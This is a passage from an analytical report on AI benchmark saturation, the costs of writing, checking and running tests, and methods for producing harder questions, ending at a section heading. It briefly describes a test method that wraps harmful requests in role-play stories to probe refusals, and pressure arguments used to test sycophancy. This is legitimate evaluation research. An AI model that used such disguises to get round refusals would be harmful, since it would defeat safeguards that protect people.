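| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The rise was fast, but the two ends of the table are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a review in June 2026 led to corrections to 12 of the 50 problems and the removal of seven. If none of those 19 problems could earn credit in their original form, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already more than half of the maximum possible score. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may therefore have come from better questions.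 The token limit for each model also rose tenfold in November 2025, after more models had begun to run out, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Contamination is an obvious suspicion because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. The comparison does not cover later models, but it suggests that Tier 4 was becoming easier for models for other reasons. Tier 4 is also another example alongside the study's four private benchmarks, since keeping most of its problems secret did not make it last longer than fourteen months.

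The corrected version has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% means 37. The three-problem gap between the two models is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to show which is better.

Tier 4 also exposes a weakness in the saturation index. For the three scores on the corrected version, the index is about 0.44, or moderate, because GPT-5.6 Sol was still well behind GPT-6 Astra. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a harder test that Epoch AI has since released, made up of 68 open problems that models must settle with computer-checked proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other AIs solved none. The index for those five scores is 0.78, or high. It therefore rates a test on which models solve almost none of the problems as more saturated than one they have nearly finished. Anyone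 using the index also needs to look at the scores.

The software around a model can matter just as much. The study listed ARC-AGI among the tests that had lasted, and the test's developers have since released a third version, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The higher score leaves almost no room for improvement on the test.

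### Easy questions and consistent answers

Epoch AI counted every attempt by every model when it stated that models had solved all of Tier 4. A single model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each, but only four were the same, so together they solved eight.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%,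 ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Simple arithmetic could account for much of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful because it shows what a 3% error rate means for someone who needs every step of a job to be right. It also spreads the models out. For the same top five models on the same questions, the saturation index drops from about 0.85 (high) on single tries to 0.48 (moderate) on consistency.

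Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Akhtar and colleagues included only text benchmarks, so their study could not have detected this weakness.

Kelly and colleagues' selection method is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. They took their categories from mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They kept a seed question, the starting point for a family, only if at least one of five recent models had failed it in four attempts and the failure was surprising.

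### Rankings and mastery

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He believes they are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he sets out the critics' case that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming, and produce scores that misrepresent what models can do, especially in comparisons with people.

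Benchmarks have driven progress despite this, and the history in the magazine article suggests why. In 2012, a neural network clearly beat other programs at classifying images on a benchmark called ImageNet, which started the boom in deep learning. The programs had all taken the same test, so people could see that the network did much better without knowing what its score meant outside the test.

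A ranking can remain valid despite many of the faults that make a score hard to interpret, as long as those faults affect every model about equally. One of the main topics of Hardt's (2024) talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* was the external validity of rankings, meaning whether the order of models on one test holds elsewhere. Training on web text makes rankings harder to rely on. An essay about his book, also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that evaluators no longer know how much test-like material each model saw in training.

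If rankings are the most reliable thing a benchmark provides, saturation removes its most valuable result and leaves only the claim that models can now do the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that this claim can be true when a well-designed test measures a clearly defined ability, and they describe saturation as neutral in itself.

The evidence that AI has mastered Tier 4 is fairly strong. Most of the problems were secret, and mathematicians had rechecked them only months earlier. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. Tier 4 tests the ability to solve very hard problems that have a short, checkable answer. It doesn't show that AI can reliably settle open problems on a fixed budget. FrontierMath Erdős had only two successes out of 68, although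 AI systems had already settled several other open problems. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, developers announce such successes without saying how many attempts failed.

Mastery should also mean that a model succeeds reliably, which a single high score cannot establish. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The best models had similar single-try scores on *Humanity's First Exam*, but they still failed to answer consistently in about one in seven families of easy questions.

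## What does it cost to write, check and run harder tests?

Benchmarks that stop being useful need replacements, and Cao and colleagues assume that people cannot afford to keep writing and running new ones. Published prices support only part of this assumption. Hard questions are expensive to write, but running a test costs a large developer very little compared with training a model. The answers to these questions are also often unreliable, even when the evaluator has plenty of money.

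### Writing the questions

The price of a question depends on how long it takes to write and what the writer earns per hour, and both rise with difficulty. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 simple requests for advice at $7 an hour. Each request took about six minutes, so the total was $560, or about 70 cents per request. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports that annotators recorded 22,000 everyday computer tasks as training data for about $20,000, or about 90 cents per task.

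The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 subject experts, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes averaged $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of those questions won nothing, and their writers worked for the chance to become co-authors of the paper.

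The organizers also rejected questions that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and only about 13,000 of these produced one the models couldn't answer. Contributors will probably waste more effort as models improve, because the models will be able to answer more of their questions.

The cost figures for FrontierMath are second-hand. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, reported that job postings apparently meant for the project offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. Assuming about 1,000 problems, the commenter estimated a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million. FrontierMath launched with 300, so the real total was probably near the lower end.

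The highest figure, $15 million, is hypothetical. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Heiner imagined a benchmark of 1,000 coding tasks for agents, each of which took a software engineer 60 hours to create. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, each task costs $15,000 and the whole set costs $15 million. He also supposed that better models make a third of the tasks useless every year, which adds $5 million annually for replacements. Heiner works for Surge, a data company that benefits if buyers believe good tasks are expensive. But 60 hours is modest compared with the weeks of research behind a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem.

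| Item | Writer | Cost of writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Request for legal advice | Undergraduate | $0.70 |
| Everyday computer task | Part-time annotator | $0.91 |
| Humanity's Last Exam question | Subject expert | $200 in prizes |
| FrontierMath problem | Mathematician | $300 to $1,000 |
| Coding task for agents (hypothetical) | Software engineer | $15,000 |

The last price is about 21,000 times the first because the engineer earns 36 times as much per hour as the undergraduate and the task takes 600 times as long to write.

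### Checking the answers

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have another qualified person solve each question without seeing the key. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates what a person would charge to solve one question: a cent or two for adding two-digit numbers, $2 to $3.50 for GSM8K and $58 for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure is rough because it multiplies the pay of GPQA's experts, about $100 an hour, by the 35 minutes that skilled non-experts spent on each question.

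For FrontierMath, checking this way can cost more than writing. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. At $100 an hour, a five-hour solution costs $500 and a three-day solution costs $2,400.

Checking costs much less when the checker sees the proposed answer. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), an expert-level test of searching through text and images, saw the answer and an AI-written explanation before judging whether the answer was correct. They needed about 10 minutes per question, and a second person spent another four minutes validating their work. At $7 an hour, that is about $1.60 per question. However, a checker who starts from a plausible explanation may accept its mistakes.

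Even expensive checks can leave the answer in doubt. When GPQA's experts tried to answer each other's questions, they were right 65% of the time. David Rein, one of GPQA's creators, wrote in a post for NYU's Alignment Research Group that up to 35% of the questions could therefore contain mistakes. Some disagreements came from the validators' own errors, since two experts in the same subfield may know different things. Settling a disagreement takes more work than answering the question, because someone has to read both solutions and work out which is right.

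Humanity's Last Exam shows how incomplete checking can leave disputed answers in a test. Its reviewers judged whether questions followed the guidelines, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. Auditors later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that answered every public question correctly would score only about 85%.

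The filter for difficulty may have made this worse. A question with a wrong answer key usually passes because every model appears to fail it. About 19% of all attempts passed the filter. If only 3% of all attempts had wrong keys and every one of those passed, they would make up 16% of the remaining questions. The 3% is an illustration, and expert review removed many questions afterward, but the example suggests why selecting questions that models fail is risky without checking every answer.

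Experts wrote FrontierMath's problems and an AI developer funded it, but it still needed extensive corrections. In June 2026, 19 months after its release, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Statistics can reduce the number of items that experts need to check. Stanford Data Science (2025) describes a method that uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious items, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Experts then examine only the flagged items, up to 84% of which turned out to be faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. It also needs results from many models, so it works better for repairing an old test than for launching a new one.

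Some benchmark developers also pay people to take the test, to show how models compare with experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered $150 per participant and $10,000 in prizes for a 4.5-hour session. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), counts 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks with a limit of eight hours each. At $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $57,000, and longer tasks would cost more.

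### Running and grading

Harder questions cost more to run because models produce longer reasoning. *Cost-of-Pass* reports that OpenAI's o1 cost about 3 cents per question to run on GSM8K, 25 cents on GPQA Diamond and 52 cents on a high-school mathematics competition. Even at the highest rate, 1,000 questions would cost only $520.

Agents cost more to test because one task can take dozens of steps, each with at least one call to the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, science, web browsing and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. Before they built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

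Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analyzed the leaderboard's records and found that a coding task from SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and its scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools and memory). One run of GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost up to $2,829. Higher spending did not always bring higher scores. According to Hugging Face, one agent cost $1,577 to score 40% on a web-browsing test, while another cost $171 to score 42%.

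*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent prices, collected in June 2026. Running three leading models once each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715, $760 and $935. On a version of the test with images, the same models cost between $641 and $2,270. The price per SWE-bench Verified task was $1.43 to $1.87, compared with a median of $3.26 in the leaderboard's records. The scaffolds differed, so this is weak evidence that prices fell, but it suggests that better models do not necessarily make an existing test more expensive.

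Falling model prices reduce the cost of running old tests more than new ones. *Cost-of-Pass* found that the lowest cost of getting a correct answer on MATH-500 halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. Much of that drop came from new models. But an evaluator testing the newest flagship model has to pay that model's price, usually on longer tasks than before.

Grading becomes a separate expense when the work is open-ended. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and scores the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face reports that running o1 on it cost about $400 per paper, while grading with the smaller o3-mini cost $66. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830, about twice as much as running the agent. A cheaper grader saves money only if its judgments are good, and someone has to check that they are.

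Repeated runs multiply all of these costs. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### A budget for an easy test and a hard one

An evaluator can use these prices to compare a large easy test with a small hard one. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a model's odds of answering correctly have doubled needs about 4,700 easy items, which the older model fails 1% of the time, or 130 hard items, which the models pass about half the time.

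The assumption for the easy test is that undergraduates write the items for $0.70 each, two people solve each item for $3.50 apiece, and a model's answer costs 3 cents. For the hard test, the assumption is that experts write questions for $200 to $1,000 each, two others solve each question for $58 apiece, and a model's answer costs 25 cents. The last column uses Heiner's price for writing and PaperBench's $466 per task for running and grading.

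| Expense | 4,700 easy items | 130 expert questions | 130 long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $3,300 | $26,000 to $130,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Checking | $32,900 | $15,100 | not included |
| Testing ten models once | $1,400 | $300 | $606,000 |
| Total | $37,600 | $41,400 to $145,400 | about $2,560,000 |

These prices come from different countries and kinds of work, so the totals could be off by a factor of a few. On these estimates, a short test of expert questions costs about one to four times as much as a long test of easy ones. Running the models costs very little for question-and-answer tests, and when the items are easy, most of the money goes to checking.

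Testing with easy items becomes more expensive as models improve. Once the error rate on those items has fallen to 0.1%, detecting the next halving takes 47,000 of them and costs about $376,000 in total. A new set of 130 harder questions would cost no more than the last one if the price per question stayed the same. But the price would probably rise, since harder questions take more of an expert's time to write and models would answer more of the candidate questions correctly.

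### Fewer tasks and shorter runs

Evaluators have found good ways to cut the cost of running a test. The savings are very large for older question-and-answer benchmarks, because many of the questions give almost the same information about which model is better. One method described by Hugging Face estimates a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 well-chosen ones, with an error of about 2%. Another method cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same.

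Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks. Tasks of middling difficulty are the most informative, so Ndzomga's method runs a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. The study's worst ranking result came from testing agents with a scaffold that had not been used in choosing the tasks. Even then, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

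Predicting the full score was harder. The chosen tasks explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest setting, but 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds. Evaluators can therefore save a lot by running only the chosen tasks to find out which agent is better, but they should be more careful about using those tasks to estimate how often an agent will fail.

Matching the full ranking is also less useful if that ranking is partly due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that differences in accuracy between agents on the leaderboard's 50-task SWE-bench test may be too small to establish which agent is better. For agents that score around 50%, a difference has to reach about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even with a typical paired comparison.

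Shi and colleagues shorten each run instead of dropping tasks. In one recorded run, the agent fixed the bug at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing a solution that already worked. Their system, EarlyEval, uses two small models trained on more than 21,000 recorded runs to recognize likely success or failure partway through. After every step, one model estimates the chance that the agent will succeed, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. When either estimate passes a set threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

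On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. This saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

In every setting, the three best agents lost more points to early stopping, on average, than the group as a whole. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, one of them lost 4.6 points, compared with an average loss of 2.0. This is probably because EarlyEval learned from weaker agents, so it stopped runs that they would have failed but a stronger agent could still have passed. If so, the method is least accurate for the models that are outgrowing the test. Shi and colleagues recommend it for comparing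 versions during development, but advise running agents to the end for official scores.

Neither method produces new questions. Both also rely on the results of earlier agents, so they can't reduce the cost of the first runs on a new benchmark. In the budget for long agent tasks, cutting the cost of running by two-thirds would save about $400,000 but wouldn't reduce the $1.95 million for writing.

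Ndzomga had to exclude SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%, the range his filter selects. As agents improve, their pass rates on the other benchmarks will rise past 70%, and the filter will have no tasks left to select unless somebody writes harder ones.

### Money, experts and time

Running tests costs a large developer little compared with training a model. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $4,400 per model, so eight full runs would cost about $36,000, less than 0.1% of the training budget. Heiner's hypothetical $15 million benchmark would be a serious expense, at 15% to 30% of that budget, but a developer could use it for many models and share the cost with others.

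For small or specialized models, evaluation can cost far more than training. Hugging Face gives the example of The Well, a collection of physics simulations that researchers use to test new model designs. Each test involves training the design 80 times, so the evaluation costs about 80 times as much as one training run.

Large developers are short of time and of people who know enough to check the answers, and money is slow to provide either. The FrontierMath job posting for a project lead was for an expected seven months of work, half as long as Tier 4 lasted before models saturated it. During audits of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer sometimes settled whether an answer was right by finding a decades-old paper that the other reviewers had missed. Extra reviewers help. On health, biology and chemistry questions, the estimated disagreement rate was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough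 to flag a question, and 18% after several experts had discussed it. Developers can therefore pay for more reliable answers, but only if enough qualified people have time to take part.

Money is often the first constraint for academics and independent evaluators. Running one agent on PaperBench costs about $9,500, including grading, and Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports the same difficulty for startups and academic labs that test reasoning models. The Hugging Face article suggests publishing full records of each run so that other groups don't have to pay for it again. The article promotes its authors' own project for doing this, but the suggestion is sensible and would cost little compared with the runs.

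A developer's funding can cover the cost of a harder test, but the developer may then own the test that an independent group uses to judge its models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. For a further set of 50 problems, OpenAI agreed to receive the questions without the solutions, though it still owns the test.

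In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the hardest part is deciding what to measure: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing, or raising a model's score on a chosen test, is expensive, but developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

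In the course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. Their main benchmark scores were too close to settle which one to use. People found the important differences, such as how the models behaved over long tasks, by working with them.

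## Can new test questions be produced as fast as models improve?

In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, enlarged its set of tasks for agents from 170 to 228, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it did this because models were improving rapidly and most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. By June METR needed harder tasks again. It had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on its abilities from the results.

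*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people can always write harder tests, but that doing so is increasingly expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for faster sources of questions, including current events, programs that generate random questions, crowds of people trying to make models fail, and the models themselves.

### Recent news and new competitions

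The easiest source of new test questions is material that people already produce for other reasons. LiveBench's developers aim to release new questions every month, based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its release date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems that appeared after the model's training data ended.

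This is a good but imperfect defense against contamination. Cao and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that a date doesn't cleanly separate new knowledge from old. A film may come out after a model's training data ends, but its publicity may have started months earlier, so the training data could already contain answers to questions about it. Contest problems carry less of this risk, unless they resemble older ones.

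Fresh questions are also scarce. RealTimeQA, which tests knowledge of current events, has about 30 new multiple-choice questions a week. A score of 50% on 30 questions has a margin of error of 18 points. Using a full year's 1,560 questions reduces the margin to 2.5 points, but a model that finished training halfway through the year may have been trained on half of them.

New questions aren't necessarily harder than old ones. People write contest problems for human contestants, whose ability changes little from year to year, so next month's contest is about as hard as last month's. Regular updates let a test use questions that models haven't seen in training, but they don't necessarily make it harder or help it separate the best models. The top five models on LiveBench, which is regularly updated, scored within 1.1 points of each other.

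### Questions generated by rules

A program can write questions without waiting for new events. *S3Eval* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that uses SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its program fills a table with random numbers, dates and strings of letters, then builds a random query. A simple query selects the values in one column wherever another column exceeds some number. The model has to work out the result by reading the table. The program gets the correct answer by running the query, so nobody has to write an answer key, and the supply of questions is practically unlimited.

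The evaluator can make questions harder by adding rows, filters or calculations. GPT-4, the best model Lei and colleagues tested, scored 68% on inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens and 43% on inputs of 4,000 to 40,000. Across models, scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those on an existing benchmark of questions about tables, and they also correlated strongly with scores on more general tests of reasoning and programming.

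A correlation like this may not hold once developers train on the task. Lei and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B, a small model that could not execute SQL queries, on a million generated examples. It did much worse on tables of unfamiliar shapes and on new kinds of query than on tables from its training. They conclude that new query templates can reveal when a model has only learned the old ones. That is a fair reading, but someone has to keep designing the templates. A model that can run code could also hand the whole query to a database, in which case its score would not measure its reasoning.

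*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a more recent generator. It combines one of 823 requests with up to three of 83 constraints that software can check, such as a limit on length. Choosing three constraints at a time gives about 92,000 combinations per request, or 76 million items in all, before removing combinations that conflict. These items measure how well a model follows instructions, so a model that writes a bad essay can still score well if it obeys the constraints.

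### Questions that current models get wrong

People can also aim for difficulty directly, as on Dynabench, an open-source platform where annotators write new test examples that challenge current models. Humanity's Last Exam applied the same idea to expert knowledge with a difficulty filter, but questions with wrong answer keys usually pass that filter.

Selecting questions that a model fails also makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose people write 1,000 candidate questions, and a model passes 800 of them 95% of the time and the other 200 half the time. If they keep every question the model fails on a single attempt, they will keep about 140. The model scores 0% on this set because it contains only questions the model failed. On a second attempt, it would pass about 88 of the 140, or 63%. A new model with the same ability would also score about 63%, and would wrongly appear to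 be much better than the old one. Evaluators can avoid this error by running the old model again on the questions they kept, or by requiring several failures before they keep a question.

A search for failures can also go too far and collect questions that every model fails. Wang, Yu and Zhang designed their method to look instead for questions that a model gets right about half the time, which are the most informative.

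### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, adds harder items whenever they are needed to test a model, so evaluators don't have to wait for someone to write a harder benchmark. As motivation, they cite the scores of Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which were 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but more than 20 points apart on the harder SuperGPQA. SuperGPQA also covers 285 disciplines, so some of that gap may come from its wider range of subjects.

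Each item combines a plain request with one or more additions that make it harder. For example, in the test of refusals, the request is harmful and the addition may be a role-playing story that disguises it. In the test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), the model answers a factual question and then receives persuasive arguments against its answer.

| What the model has to do | Requests | Additions | Items in the starting bank |
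|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | 875 | 397 | 293 |
| Answer harmless requests that look harmful | 1,500 | 52 | 299 |
| Follow several constraints at once | 823 | 83 | 183 |
| Keep a correct answer under pressure | 1,080 | 47 | 416 |

To build the starting bank, Wang and colleagues ran nine reference models 40 times on each candidate item. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. They then fitted the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

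P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of passing is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

A new model first takes a short adaptive test. After each item, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks another that the model has about an even chance of passing. If the estimate falls within the range of the nine reference models, the test ends.

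If the estimate falls outside that range, the software searches for new items. In each round it picks a request, decides how many additions to use, chooses additions that are compatible, and tries the combined item on the model. It then gives the item a reward:

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the model's pass rate. An item that the model passes half the time earns 1, one that it passes 90% of the time earns 0.2, and one that it always passes or always fails earns nothing. The software goes back more often to the requests and additions that earned the most. It uses more additions when items turn out too easy and fewer when they turn out too hard.

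The search is meant to find 50 items near the model's limit. The nine reference models then attempt each item 40 times, and their 18,000 responses are used to place the new items on the existing scale. Finally, the software re-estimates the new model's ability from the enlarged bank.

Wang and colleagues checked the starting bank by leaving out one reference model at a time. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and no model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.08 units. They also tested the search on each of the nine reference models in all four categories. In 29 of these 36 cases, the Rasch model predicted an average pass rate between 40% and 60% on the items found. The prediction furthest from that range was 83%, for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. Stronger models generally received harder items, as intended.

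The predictions were much less accurate for single items. The typical gap between predicted and actual pass rates was 14 to 34 points, compared with about 8 from chance alone. One number for ability and one for difficulty therefore describe these items only roughly.

The most relevant test used five models from families not represented among the reference models. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model fell outside the range of the bank. Wang and colleagues report the full extension for six of these. The table compares the short adaptive test with a test on the whole bank, before and after adding the new items.

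| Model and category | Short test | Whole bank | Short test with new items | Whole bank with new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmless requests | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, constraints | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
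| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, pressure | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The average disagreement between the short test and the whole bank fell from 0.68 units to 0.31. Some of that drop is automatic, because both estimates now include the same 50 or so new items. In the constraints category, the disagreement grew. The extension works, but the resulting ability estimates are less certain than their published standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05 imply. Those errors treat the difficulty of every item as known exactly, and the remaining differences are much larger than them.

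For the strongest models, the reference panel is likely to be the main obstacle. The best reference model on harmful requests has an ability of 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.28 after the extension. The reference model should pass an item at Falcon's level about 10% of the time, or about four times in 40 attempts, which is enough to roughly estimate the item's difficulty. If a new model were five units ahead of the panel, the best reference model would pass items at the new model's level only 0.7% of the time. It would fail all 40 attempts on about three-quarters of those items, so they could not be placed on the scale.

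The panel therefore has to improve along with the models. This is manageable because evaluators can add last year's best models to it, and a new leader is rarely five units ahead of everything else. But the largest model on the current panel has 72 billion parameters and the new models had at most 14 billion, so the published results do not show how well the method works for frontier models.

The search is also limited in the kinds of difficulty it can produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can only combine requests and additions that someone has already collected. Three of their four categories concern a model's behavior, and only one, following constraints, is an ability in the ordinary sense. Adding constraints makes an instruction harder to follow, but it cannot turn a writing exercise into a research problem.

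### Tests that models write

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation relies on language models to combine the pieces of an item and judge the answers in three of the four categories. Other systems use models for even more of the work. Cao and colleagues describe methods in which a model rewrites existing questions to add constraints, deepen the reasoning or insert irrelevant information. In Self-Instruct, a model starts from a handful of examples and writes thousands of new tasks along with their answers. In LLM-as-Examiner, a model writes questions based on thousands of descriptions of subject areas, then writes follow-up questions that go deeper.

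These methods can produce enough questions, but the model that writes the test limits its quality. If a model writes both the questions and the answer key, the key is reliable only where that model can solve its own questions. Suppose it gets 80% of them right. A perfect model would score 80% on the test, while the model that wrote it would score 100%, as long as it repeated its own mistakes. The test would rank the weaker model higher, and it would also favor other models that make the same mistakes, such as those trained on the weaker model's output.

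A stronger model could check the answers, which works well for tests of weaker models. This fails for the strongest model, usually the one that matters most, because no stronger model exists to check its test. Human experts could check it instead, but they bring back the expense and delay that generating questions automatically was supposed to avoid.

The objection assumes that checking an answer takes as much ability as finding it. This is often false.

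### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Factoring is a simple example. A program picks two prime numbers, 1,009 and 2,003, and gives a model their product, 2,021,027, to factor. The program already has the answer and can check any reply with one multiplication. Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes up to 169 divisions. Adding a digit to both primes makes this search about seven times longer but the multiplication only slightly harder. Better factoring methods exist, but the published methods for ordinary computers still become impractical long before multiplication does.

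A very simple program can set factoring problems that no current model can solve, but factoring is a poor test of general ability. A model with access to a computer would run a standard factoring program, and its success would depend mostly on how long the evaluator let the program run. Scores would stay near 100% up to a certain size of number and then fall to zero, and that size would depend more on the hardware than on the model.

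Machine-checked proof is more useful. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps before it. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is even because 2i + 1 and 2j + 1 add up to 2(i + j + 1), which is a multiple of two. The checker does not need to be able to find the proof to confirm each step, and it checks a proof of ten thousand lines in the same way. Neither the evaluator nor the checker has to be better at mathematics than the model, which removes the circularity.

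Producing such problems is still not automatic. LeanDojo quickly extracts theorems and proofs from existing Lean projects, but models may have seen these public proofs. Unproved statements avoid this problem, but some may be false, and their difficulty is unknown until something solves them. Many may be too hard to separate today's models, as on FrontierMath Erdős. Someone also has to make sure that each formal statement expresses the intended problem, because a small error can make a deep conjecture trivial.

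These tests leave out work that no program can check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, gives designing experiments and proposing research ideas as examples. Evaluators can score such work with an AI judge or count how many of a human expert's ideas the model reproduces. But the judge may be wrong, and a good new idea may not be on the expert's list. According to the post, most people probably rely on their daily experience with the models instead.

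This omission probably makes models look better than they are. Developers can use automatic checks in training as well as in testing, so the abilities that are easiest to test are also the easiest to improve. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks agents do best on software tasks that take little effort to verify and need few new ideas. The post also used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks, but the results were less clear-cut, and they left the author more inclined to think that simple, measurable properties of a task do not explain where agents excel.

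### METR's test of AI-designed evaluations

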